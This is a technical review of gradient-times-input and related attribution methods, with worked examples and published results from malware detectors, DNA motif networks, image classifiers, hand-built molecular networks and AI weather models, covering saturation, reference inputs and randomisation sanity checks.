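Some newer detectors discard rare features before training. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark for malware detection over time, reduces 501,525 Drebin-style features to 2,390 by dropping those that hardly vary between apps, including any that occur in fewer than about 0.1% of them. This would remove the SmsWatcher component names. Names learned from one sample can't dominate the explanations of such a detector, but the detector also can't use them to recognise a rare family.

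Researchers still disagree about how to judge the explanations. *Explainable AI in Android Malware Detection* (Yu, 2024) compared four explanation methods on Android malware detectors using two measures, and the best method depended on the measure. SHAP had the highest soundness rate, 97.41%, and LIME had the highest consistency rate, 69.94%.

*Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention* (2025) has a more direct test, which compares the code its detector highlights with code already known to be malicious. The detector works on a graph of the calls within an app and highlights the parts that led to its decision. The test used artificially constructed malware and real samples in which people had tagged the malicious code by hand. The detector found 97.92% of the malicious classes (units of program code) and 97.23% of the malicious methods within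 them. This test is harder than asking whether a list of permissions looks plausible, and more useful to an analyst who has to find the malicious code. But a detector could in principle highlight malicious code and still reach the right decision for other reasons.

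## DNA sequences: missed patterns and the methods that followed

Gradient-times-input leaves only present features in an explanation, but it can assign zero relevance to a present feature that mattered. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Not Just A Black Box*. They had noticed that multiplying the gradient by the input made explanations of photographs much clearer, and they justified the product as an estimate of how the score would change if the input went to zero. In the same paper's DNA example, however, the method missed one of the two patterns that the decision depended on.

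### Half of the evidence

DNA is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Proteins that control genes attach to short patterns of letters called motifs. Biologists train networks to predict the activity of a stretch of DNA and then look for the letters that influenced each prediction, hoping to find the motifs.

One-hot encoding gives each position four entries, so a 200-letter sequence becomes 800 numbers, 600 of them zero. Gradient-times-input keeps only the gradient for the letter present at each position.

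Shrikumar and colleagues generated artificial sequences of 200 letters. Positive sequences contained both GATA and CAGATG, while negative ones contained only one of the two, once or twice. Random letters filled the rest of each sequence. The network slid 20 detectors, each 15 letters wide, along the sequence and combined their outputs in later layers. Its auROC was 0.907, meaning it scored a random positive sequence above a random negative one 90.7% of the time. Most of its errors came from patterns that had arisen by chance. This is expected because more than half of all random 200-letter sequences contain GATA.

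A sequence needs both patterns to be positive, so a good explanation of a positive sequence should mark both. In the paper's example, gradient-times-input missed GATA. DeepLIFT, the method the paper introduced, marked both patterns. Shrikumar and colleagues don't report how often this happened across their sequences.

### Flat stretches

They blame saturation. Many networks are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero, so a ReLU's output is flat on the negative side. The paper illustrates the problem with a network of two inputs, and these formulas reproduce its numbers:

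y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 2)

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.2·y

With a reference input of zeros, y is 2 and the score is 0.5. If both inputs are −1, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so y is 0 and the score is 0.1. Together the inputs lower the score by 0.4. But a small change in either input leaves the sum negative, so both gradients are zero and gradient-times-input is zero too. An analyst who sees a relevance of zero can't tell whether the feature is absent, has no influence, or is present where small changes don't affect the score.

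Removing the features one at a time helps only partly. Setting x₂ to zero raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, but setting x₁ to zero changes nothing. A second example, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, defeats removal completely:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

If both features are 1, the score is 1, and it falls to 0 only when both are removed. A sequence with two copies of a motif could behave the same way. That would also be a problem for in silico mutagenesis, which tries every possible single-letter change and reruns the network each time. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* describes this method as the gold standard for scoring mutations. The method takes three runs per letter, or 600 for a sequence of 200 letters, and could still give both copies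 low scores.

Saturation may not explain the missing GATA pattern. The DNA network used PReLUs, which replace the flat side of a ReLU with a line whose slope is learned during training. Unless that slope was zero, saturation in these units would have shrunk the relevances without erasing them.

### Three ways around a zero slope

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, takes the slopes along a straight path from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

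relevance of feature i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

The integral is the average slope along the path. In the two-input network, the sum inside the ReLU falls from 2 to −1 along the path, so the ReLU is active for the first two thirds. The slope for x₁ is 0.2 there and zero afterwards, which averages 0.133. Multiplying this by the change in x₁, −1, gives a relevance of −0.133. The relevance of x₂ is twice that, −0.267. Together they equal −0.4, the whole change in the score. Completeness always holds for this method, because a function's slopes along a path add up to its total change. The drawback is computing time, since a good approximation of the average takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

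DeepLIFT needs only one pass backwards through the network. In its basic version, the Rescale rule, it replaces the slope of each unit with a ratio of differences:

(g(z) − g(z′)) / (z − z′)

Here g is the unit's function, such as a ReLU, z is the sum that enters it, and z′ is the same sum for the reference input. In the example, the ratio is (0 − 2)/(−1 − 2) = 2/3, which gives the same relevances as Integrated Gradients.

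Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score itself and passes it back layer by layer. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its sum zⱼ. In the version known as the ε-rule,

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

The sum zⱼ includes the bias, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In the example, LRP distributes a score of 0.1. Since y is 0, it contributed nothing to that score, so LRP assigns all of it to the bias and both inputs get zero.

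Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP and DeepLIFT also multiply an input by a kind of gradient, with another number in place of each unit's slope. The two-input network has only one ReLU, so all four methods fit in one table.

| Method | Number used as the ReLU's slope | Its value here | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | g′(z) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, ε-rule | g(z)/z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
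| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (g(z) − g(z′))/(z − z′) | 2/3 | −0.133 | −0.267 |
| Integrated Gradients | average slope along the path | 2/3 | −0.133 | −0.267 |

In most of Ancona and colleagues' experiments, DeepLIFT approximated Integrated Gradients closely and ran much faster. The exception was a recurrent network that multiplies units together, where DeepLIFT also loses completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists attention and some normalisation layers as other cases where DeepLIFT no longer approximates Integrated Gradients.

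Sundararajan and colleagues also object that DeepLIFT and LRP depend on how a network computes its score, so two networks with the same output for every input can get different explanations. Gradients and Integrated Gradients don't have this problem. The paper argues that a few such requirements single out Integrated Gradients as the natural choice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims, and they offer four sets of requirements that do single out the method.

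### When the methods agree

For a linear model with a reference input of zeros, all four methods give weight times value, and so does removing one feature at a time. Ancona and colleagues also prove that if the relevances in every group of features add up to the effect of removing that group, the model must behave linearly. They found that a shallow network trained on film reviews came close to behaving this way, with each word contributing almost independently of its context.

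In a ReLU network, LRP's ε-rule gives exactly gradient-times-input, provided that the sums include the biases and ε is negligible. An active ReLU outputs the sum it receives, so when LRP divides by that sum, the sum and the output cancel. This leaves the input multiplied by the gradient, which is the product of the weights along each active path to the score, added up over all such paths. An inactive ReLU passes back nothing in either method. With this rule, LRP therefore has the same saturation problem as gradient-times-input.

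LRP behaves differently with sigmoids, S-shaped units that output 0.5 when their sum is zero. For a sum of 0.01, the ratio of output to sum, g(z)/z, is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP then assigned nearly all the relevance to a few features.

The most useful case of agreement concerns ReLU networks without biases. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, start from the fact that such a network scales with its input:

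f(αx) = α·f(x) for every α ≥ 0

Doubling the input doubles every sum in the first layer. Each ReLU stays on the same side of zero and doubles its output, and the same happens in every later layer. So no ReLU switches on or off between the reference input of zeros and x, and the slopes are the same all along the path. Their average is the slope at x, so Integrated Gradients equals gradient-times-input.

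Completeness follows directly. The entries of gradient-times-input add up to the rate at which f(αx) grows with α, as with the Android detectors. Here f(αx) is α·f(x), which grows at the rate f(x):

Σ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x) = f(x) − f(0)

The last step holds because a network without biases has a score of zero when all its inputs are zero. Without its biases, the two-input network has the score 0.2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), which is zero at both (0, 0) and (−1, −1). The score doesn't change between these inputs, so the zero relevances are correct.

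Hesse and colleagues trained three image networks with and without biases. Accuracy in the table is the share of photographs whose correct class was among the network's top five. The last two columns give the average relative difference between gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients.

| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
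| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences that remain come from approximating the integral. Removing biases reduces accuracy only modestly, though ResNet-50 makes about a fifth more errors without them. The figures for ordinary networks are harder to reconcile with *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, which cites theory and experiments as evidence that common methods behave like gradient-times-input on deep ReLU networks. Perhaps the methods often produce similar-looking maps even when the individual relevances differ greatly.

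### One score, two necessary patterns

Completeness fixes only the total, and the total can go to the wrong features. Take a score that equals the smaller of two inputs, which a network can compute without biases:

min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the score is 1. Its slope is 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so gradient-times-input gives x₂ all the credit. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule do the same, even though removing either input reduces the score to 0.

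A network that requires both GATA and CAGATG may work much like this, with the weaker match getting all the relevance. For this kind of function, Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective whether to credit only the limiting input or to split the credit equally, as Shapley values do. But for a biologist looking for motifs, a method that leaves out a necessary one is clearly worse.

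The 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues adds a second rule to DeepLIFT, RevealCancel, to deal with this. It treats the positive and negative contributions to a unit separately and averages each one's effect over the two orders in which they can be added. In the example, x₁ contributes +3 to the ReLU's sum and x₂ contributes −1. Adding +3 raises the ReLU's output by 3 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes second, or 2.5 on average. Adding −1 changes the output by 0 if it comes first and by −1 if it comes second, or −0.5 on average. The score is x₁ minus the ReLU's output, so x₁ gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and x₂ gets 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5.

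The same paper has a more thorough DNA test, which used random sequences of 200 letters with up to three copies each of the motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, inserted. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter had neither, and the rest had only one. A network learned to predict whether each sequence contained GATA1, TAL1, and both together. For the "both" prediction, gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule all occasionally gave a strong TAL1 match no positive relevance even though both motifs were present, while RevealCancel never did. Saturation doesn't affect Integrated Gradients the way it affects the raw slope, which suggests that the "both" rule caused its misses.

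Gradient-times-input also made the opposite error and gave weak matches too much relevance, including a chance CAGTTG in place of CAGATG. A single ReLU with a bias of −10 shows how this happens:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 10)

If a model's score is max(0, x − 10), gradient-times-input is zero just below x = 10 and jumps to about 10 just above it. At x = 10.1, the score is only 0.1, but the slope is 1, so gradient-times-input is 10.1. The difference of −10 comes from the bias, which isn't assigned to any feature. In the DNA test, gradient-times-input scores also jumped once a match reached a certain strength and hardly rose after that, whereas DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients scores increased more gradually.

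How much these problems matter depends on the network. The same paper describes a test on handwritten digits that ranked pixels by relevance and erased up to 20% of each image to turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient-times-input, and the paper concludes that saturation and jumps are not common in that network.

### Four entries that add up to one

The four entries that encode a position in a DNA sequence always add up to 1, so setting a letter's entry to zero leaves a gap that no real sequence has. The gradient for a single letter also describes impossible inputs, because the network is never trained on positions whose entries add up to 0.9 or 1.1.

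Every DNA sequence has exactly one letter at each position, so part of every slope is arbitrary. Suppose a network has a bias of 5. Removing the bias and adding 5 to the weights of all four letters at the tenth position leaves the score of every real sequence unchanged, but it gives whichever letter is at that position 5 more relevance. A DNA network can therefore give up such a bias without losing accuracy, but completeness becomes less meaningful because one letter's relevance now includes a constant that belongs to no letter.

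Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove the arbitrary part by subtracting the average of the four slopes at each position:

corrected slope for letter a = slope for a − (slope for A + slope for C + slope for G + slope for T)/4

This removes the part of the gradient that points out of the set of inputs whose entries add up to 1. The example below uses invented slopes for a position where the sequence has an A.

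| Letter | Slope | Corrected slope |
|---|---|---|
| A (present) | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| G | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| T | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Gradient-times-input gives this A a relevance of 2.0. But all four letters have nearly the same slope, so replacing the A with any other letter would barely change the score. The corrected relevance of zero describes this better. The correction does not change the differences between slopes, which estimate the effect of swapping letters.

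The correction is equivalent to choosing a different reference input. If the reference has 1/4 for every letter, adding up the relevances at each position gives the slope for the present letter minus the average slope. In their 2017 test, Shrikumar and colleagues used the letters' background frequencies (0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3) as the reference for gradient-times-input and the other methods. Those frequencies also add up to 1, so the arbitrary part still cancels.

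Their 2016 paper had come even closer to the later correction. It recommends subtracting the average from the four first-layer weights at each position of a detector and adjusting the bias to compensate, which changes the slopes in exactly the same way. DeepLIFT ran on weights adjusted like this when it found GATA. Shrikumar and colleagues don't state whether gradient-times-input also ran on adjusted weights. If it didn't, some of DeepLIFT's advantage may have come from the adjustment rather than from its handling of saturation.

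Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences with known motifs, using four kinds of network and training each 50 times. On three measures, the correction consistently and substantially improved agreement with the true motifs for the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and two related methods. Two of the three measures use only the slope for the letter present at each position, so they test gradient-times-input itself.

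The arbitrary part of the gradient was often large. The angle between the gradient and the permitted directions was more than 30° at about 20–40% of positions, more than 45° at 10–20%, and more than 60° at 5–15%. At 60°, the arbitrary part accounts for three quarters of the gradient's squared length. It was larger in networks that started training from larger random weights, presumably because nothing in training removes a component that has no effect on real sequences.

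Nobody knows the true relevances for real DNA, so the researchers used the average of 50 networks' explanations as a stand-in. Explanations improved most at positions with large angles. This is weaker evidence, since 50 similar networks could share the same mistakes. The researchers also warn that the change is subtle in many individual cases and that other kinds of noise remain. But the correction takes one line of code and rarely made an explanation look worse, so their advice to always apply it seems sensible. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) still lists slopes towards impossible sequences as a source of noise.

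Real sequences do not fully determine even the corrected slopes, because the score can curve freely between one letter and another, as the RBF detector's score did between a feature's absence and its presence.

### Networks with known rules

Explanations are hard to evaluate on real DNA. Researchers often measure how much the letters marked as relevant overlap with a known motif, but *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) found that the overlap expected by chance varies 3.6-fold across 268 proteins. The variation comes entirely from motif length and the width of the sequence given to the network. An overlap of 0.06 could therefore be good for one protein and no better than chance for another.

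The simulation program *inMOTIFin* (2025) creates artificial sequences by inserting GATA and TAL motifs into a background sequence, then compares the network's outputs before and after the insertion. The reference is therefore a complete sequence rather than a string of gaps. But a trained network may still use a different rule from the one its designers intended, so an explanation that looks odd could accurately describe what the network does.

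Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) remove this ambiguity in *WOMBAT* by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand instead of training them. Each network detects one particular arrangement of atoms in a molecule, and none made an error when tested on molecules with its arrangement and on more than five million without it. The inputs are one-hot codes for each atom's element and its number of hydrogens.

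Every network has two versions that differ in their final step. One outputs the strongest match found anywhere in the molecule. The other limits the output to 1, so the score stays constant once the network has detected the arrangement. The table gives the auROC averaged over the 14 networks. The auROC here is the chance that an atom in the arrangement gets a higher relevance than an atom outside it.

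| Method | Strongest match | Output limited to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.987 | 0.989 |

In the limited version, saturation is complete: every slope is zero, so gradient-times-input does no better than guessing on any of the 14 networks. Matuszek and colleagues caution that their networks show that the failure can occur, but not how often it does in trained networks, whose outputs are seldom perfectly flat.

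In the other version, gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients have the same auROC to three decimals on 13 of the 14 networks. Hesse and colleagues' result probably explains much of this. If a network without biases multiplies together k values that are each scaled by α, its output grows with the kth power of α. Integrated Gradients then equals gradient-times-input divided by k, so both methods rank the atoms identically. Both score lower on molecules that contain the arrangement more than once, because the gradients depend only on the strongest match and the other copies receive no attribution.

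Multiplying by the input did no better than the raw gradient in this test. The scoring adds up the absolute relevances of all of an atom's entries, so a gradient on the entry for a different element still counts towards the right atom. Grouping the features this way largely removes the problem of absent features.

Integrated Gradients also makes mistakes. On one of the limited networks, it ranked at least one outside atom too high in about 15% of molecules. Atoms are only partly present along the path from zero, and an atom that has no effect on the finished molecule can briefly affect the score there. To exaggerate this effect, Matuszek and colleagues rebuilt another network with unnecessary layers that pass information between neighbouring atoms. Its output for every real molecule stayed the same, but the share of molecules with a perfect explanation fell from 100% to 7.6%. Sundararajan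 and colleagues prove that the method's explanations don't depend on a network's inner workings, but the proof applies only to networks that give the same output for every input. The original and rebuilt networks give different outputs when atoms are partly present.

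## Recoded and randomised image classifiers: how much of the result comes from the input

Gradient-times-input gives absent features no relevance only if absence is coded as zero. Suppose the designers of the six-feature Android detector had coded absent features as 1 and present ones as 0. To keep every app's score the same, they would reverse the sign of every weight and raise the bias from −0.6 to 3.0. The app's non-zero entries would then be the three features it lacks, with products of −2.0 for the rare web address, −1.5 for READ_SMS and +0.9 for GET_ACCOUNTS. Their shares would be −45%, −34% and +20%, and the share for SEND_SMS would fall from 60% to zero.

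These numbers are correct, but they compare the app with a strange baseline. A vector of zeros now describes an app with all six features, which would score 3.0. The actual app scores 0.4, and the three products add up to the difference, −2.6, so they explain why the app looks less malicious than one with all six features.

A more common recoding subtracts each feature's average. This has the same effect as using the average app as the reference, so an absent feature with weight w and frequency p gets a relevance of −w·p.

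The table compares the three codings. From top to bottom, the frequencies used for the last column are 0.1%, 5%, 5%, 20%, 96% and 90%. All except LAUNCHER's are invented.

| Feature | In the app? | Share if present = 1 | Share if absent = 1 | Share after subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare web address | no | 0% | −45% | −0.1% |
| READ_SMS | no | 0% | −34% | −5% |
| SEND_SMS | yes | 60% | 0% | 79% |
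| GET_ACCOUNTS | no | 0% | 20% | 12% |
| LAUNCHER | yes | −25% | 0% | −1% |
| INTERNET | yes | 15% | 0% | 2% |

All three columns explain the same decision by the same detector. The raw gradient is more stable than gradient-times-input, because swapping 0 and 1 only reverses its signs and subtracting averages doesn't change it.

### Black pixels

In images, zero usually means black. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) introduced averaging the gradients over noisy copies of an image to get a cleaner picture. Smilkov and colleagues also discuss multiplying the result by the image, and warn that pixels with a value of 0 can then never show up. If a classifier recognises a black ball on a white background, the explanation will never highlight the ball, however large the gradients there are. If white were coded as 0, the background would disappear instead.

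Smilkov and colleagues write that the product looks sharper than the gradient, but that some of this sharpness may come from the input image. An edge between black and white in the image produces an edge in the explanation even if the gradient has none. They still consider the product a reasonable measure of contribution, as in a linear model, and show images of their explanations with and without multiplying by the input.

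### The same digits, shifted

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned the coding problem into an experiment. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and it reached 98.3% accuracy. They then built a second network for the same digits coded from −1 to 0. It has the same weights, and only the biases in its first layer differ. If m is the shift added to every image, a unit with weights w and bias b gets the new bias b − w·m, so that

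w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Every unit receives the same sum as before, so both networks give the same output and the same raw gradient for each digit, but gradient-times-input gave different pictures. In the second network's input, white strokes have the value 0 and the black background has the value −1, so the fully white parts of the digit get no relevance and the background can get a lot.

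An obvious reply is that a shifted input needs a shifted reference. Zero means a black image to one network and a white image to the other, so the two products measure contributions from different starting points. If both explanations start from the same picture x₀, the shift cancels:

(x + m) − (x₀ + m) = x − x₀

Kindermans and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients gave identical pictures for both networks when the reference was a black image, but different pictures when the reference was a vector of zeros.

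They did not think this settled the matter. In another test, they shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant and again adjusted the biases to compensate. Their rule for the reference, a uniform image with the lowest pixel value in the data, no longer cancelled the shift, and the checkerboard appeared in the explanations. They could even choose what the explanation would show. To make the product for one particular image equal a drawing s, they solved for the shift, entry by entry:

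m = s/∇f(x) − x

When the shift s was a drawing of a cat, the explanation of a digit visibly contained the cat, even with s limited to ±0.3 to keep the digit readable. Among the methods that attribute the score to pixels, only PatternAttribution was unaffected, because it takes its reference from how the pixels vary together in the data.

The reply still works here, because a reference containing the same checkerboard or cat would restore the original explanation. So would subtracting the average image before giving the data to either network. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes any change under such a shift as unwanted sensitivity. That seems too harsh on gradient-times-input if the reference hasn't moved with the data. But correcting the reference requires knowing the shift, and whoever prepares the data can change the explanations without changing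 any decisions. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a person would notice a cat in an image of a digit but might not notice similar tampering in audio or text. A list of app permissions would be just as hard to check by eye.

### Random weights

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down to the input. In separate runs, they randomised a single layer and kept the trained weights in the others. They used Inception v3, a large network trained on photographs, and two kinds of small network trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

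They used four measures to compare the explanations before and after. Two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare how the pixels rank by relevance, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The other two compare the visible structure of the pictures. As a check, they compared gradient-times-input explanations with pure noise, and all four measures were within 0.003 of zero.

For gradient-times-input, the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. On Inception v3 it followed the same curve as the correlation for the raw gradient. The explanations were still similar by the other three measures, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised. So the signed ranking of gradient-times-input can be as sensitive as that of the raw gradient while the explanation still looks much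 the same to a person.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but not use to predict anything new. The signs of the gradient-times-input relevances changed, but the digit was still clearly visible. The input was particularly visible in explanations of sparse images like these digits, whose background pixels are zero. An analyst could easily have mistaken these explanations for those of a network trained on the correct labels.

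Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did worse because its pictures hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights. They compare the method to an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without a trained model.

### Why the product resembles the image

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also tests how much of the similarity comes from the input by multiplying photographs by random numbers instead of gradients. When the same photograph was multiplied by two unrelated sets of random numbers, the results were still similar.

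A note by Sundararajan and Taly (2018) shows how zeros produce this result. It discusses an earlier version of the study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, which compared explanations by absolute value only. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit are black, and with a black reference image they all get zero relevance under any network. These pixels tie for last place in both rankings, which raises the rank correlation.

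We can calculate the size of the effect. If a share z of the features is zero and the absolute relevances of the rest are in unrelated orders, the expected correlation for a long list of features is

ρ = 3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

| Input | Share of zeros | Expected rank correlation of absolute relevances |
|---|---|---|
| No zeros | 0% | 0 |
| Half zeros | 50% | 0.86 |
| Typical handwritten digit | 80% | 0.98 |
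| Average app in Drebin's data | 99.99% | above 0.99999999 |

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation for Integrated Gradients dropped to about 0.4. It stayed above zero because bright pixels still tend to get larger products than grey ones. Images multiplied by random numbers gave almost the same value, 0.424. With the signs restored, the correlation fell to 0.0 even with the black pixels included.

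App features have no brightness, so the correlation of 0.4 would disappear too. A fair randomisation test for an Android detector would therefore compare only the features present in the app and keep the signs of their scores. If the test included the half a million absent features, which all score zero, any two explanations of the same app would look almost identical when ranked by absolute value.

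Even an untrained detector gives an analyst a believable list of features. In the six-feature example, random weights would still give an explanation made up of SEND_SMS, LAUNCHER and INTERNET, with SEND_SMS first about a third of the time. For an app with 48 features, two unrelated rankings would share about two of their top ten. With the raw gradient, two random top tens out of 545,000 features would almost never overlap. An explanation that lists only features the app has is therefore no evidence that the detector has learned anything, though the order and signs of those features could be informative.

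Sundararajan and Taly found that the sum of the Integrated Gradients relevances approached zero as they randomised the network, because the score for the original class collapsed. The pictures didn't show this because each was rescaled to the full range of brightness. L1 normalisation would also hide it.

Sundararajan and Taly argue that the earlier study did not show these methods to be untrustworthy, and they state that they have not shown them to be trustworthy either. They also agree that pictures need more care, since people look at them rather than at the numbers. The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. The later study by Adebayo and colleagues also reports signed correlations, and it mainly warns against judging explanations by eye.

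### Later criticism of the test

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of the multiplication by running Integrated Gradients on an Inception network with and without the final multiplication by the input. Without it, the structural similarity between the explanations before and after randomisation was almost half as large. On a language model that classified film reviews, the explanations became dissimilar after randomisation with or without the multiplication. The language model represents each word by a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the relevances in each list, so positive and negative values could cancel. They recommend comparing explanations with and without the multiplication, which takes little computation and would expose most of the problems in this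 section.

The result also depends on the choice of images. If an image contains a single object on an empty background, a good explanation and a meaningless one may both outline the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Raw gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their explanations differed visibly from those for a random network. This version of the test gave no reason to prefer either method, although Guided Backpropagation had clearly failed the original.

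*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) criticises the procedure itself. There are at least two reasons for caution. While only the top layers are random, the lower ones still contain what the network learned, so some similarity is legitimate. Also, a method that returned fresh random numbers each time would pass perfectly, so passing the test can't show that an explanation is right.

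Researchers were still using the test in 2025 and 2026, mostly as a minimum requirement. *Unifying VXAI* lists it among the standard measures and cites later work on its limits. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the test's shortcomings but keeps it as a complementary check. SplitLRP, one of the methods tested there, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the network's last three layers were randomised. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* asks authors to report at least one randomisation check and says a largely insensitive method should not be used alone to support strong claims about a model's reasoning.

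The details of the randomisation test still vary. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers picked at random and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation. An explanation whose signs all flipped would count as unchanged under this rule, so the old disagreement about signs remains.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using random networks more widely, as the null hypothesis in a statistical test of any interpretability finding. For probing, which trains a small model to read information from a network's internal values, such a test removed some false discoveries and made other effects substantially smaller. The paper calls avoiding these errors a low bar and argues that an explanation should also help people predict and change what a model does. I think it is about right to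 treat the test as a minimum requirement.

### When zero is an ordinary value

For an app, zero means that something is missing, but for a temperature or a wind speed it is an ordinary value. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, study this with the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations used as a simple model of chaotic weather. Its state is three numbers, x, y and z, which trace a butterfly-shaped path. A small network learned to predict the state a short time ahead, with an R² of 0.9999.

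One of the equations gives the rate at which y changes:

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

At x = 0 and z = 15, the slope of this rate with respect to x is 13, but the slope times the value of x is 0. The system is most sensitive near the middle of the butterfly, where x and y are both close to zero and a small push can send the path into the other wing. The raw gradients peaked there, but gradient-times-input gave x and y little relevance.

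The state with all three values at zero is also a poor reference, because the system never visits it. Normalising the inputs by subtracting their averages makes the average state the reference. This is easier to interpret, but the system may not be able to reach that state either.

Higgs and colleagues could check the explanations because the equations are known. They calculated the true slopes, those slopes multiplied by the state, and the slopes averaged along a path from a reference. The size of each method's relevances correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching calculation, leaving out one variant of LRP, and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a calculation meant for another kind of method. Signed relevances from the raw-gradient group were almost uncorrelated with those from the group that includes gradient-times-input (−0.08 to 0.02). The two groups therefore disagreed because they estimated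 different quantities, and each group estimated its own quantity well.

The explanations were generally closest to their physical references in the unstable middle region, even though the network's forecasts were worse there. In the stable wings, errors grow slowly, so a network can predict well with the wrong slopes.

### Measuring from the climate average

Ballandies, Chiu and Tessone (2026), in *Calibrating Attribution Proxies for Reward Allocation in Participatory Weather Sensing*, wanted a way to pay the owners of weather sensors according to how much their data influence a forecast. They used two AI weather models, FourCastNet and SFNO, and calculated

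relevance = slope × (value − climate average)

They call this gradient-times-input, although the reference is the climate average, not zero. To check it, they replaced one variable at a time, such as pressure, with its climate average everywhere and measured how much the forecast error changed. They ranked 24 variables by this change and compared the ranking with the rankings by relevance. In a separate task, they used relevance to choose the 20 most useful of 468 locations in Europe.

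| | Raw gradient | Slope × difference from average | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with removal, 24 variables | −0.186 | 0.430 | 0.520 |
| Share of the best possible result, 20 locations, FourCastNet | 93.9% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Share of the best possible result, 20 locations, SFNO | 94.6% | 94.5% | 94.5% |

The raw gradient was misleading for ranking variables because it depends on each variable's scale. Multiplying it by the variable's difference from its average corrects for this. The multiplication made almost no difference when choosing locations, because each location's total covers the same set of variables, so differences in scale have little effect. Picking the locations nearest to the forecast target did almost as well, with 91.4% and 93.8%.

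With zeros as the reference, Integrated Gradients agreed with the removal test even better, by 0.32 on average, even though the removal test used climate averages. Ballandies and colleagues take this as evidence that the agreement doesn't come from using the same average for both the reference and the removal test. It also means that matching the reference to the removal method is not always best, though it's unclear why. With the weather six hours earlier as the reference, every relevance was zero, which is odd because completeness would then require both weather states to produce the same forecast.

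Using the climate average as the reference also affects who gets paid. A reading equal to the average gets no relevance, even if it is informative on a day when the forecast could have gone either way. Simulated cheats who exaggerated their readings' distance from the average by 10–50% raised their scores by 0.3–4.6%. Cheats who had no sensor and simply submitted the average still kept 94% of an honest station's score with FourCastNet and 86% with SFNO, perhaps because a location's score also includes variables they did not fake.

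## Malware detectors: removing top features and predicting robustness

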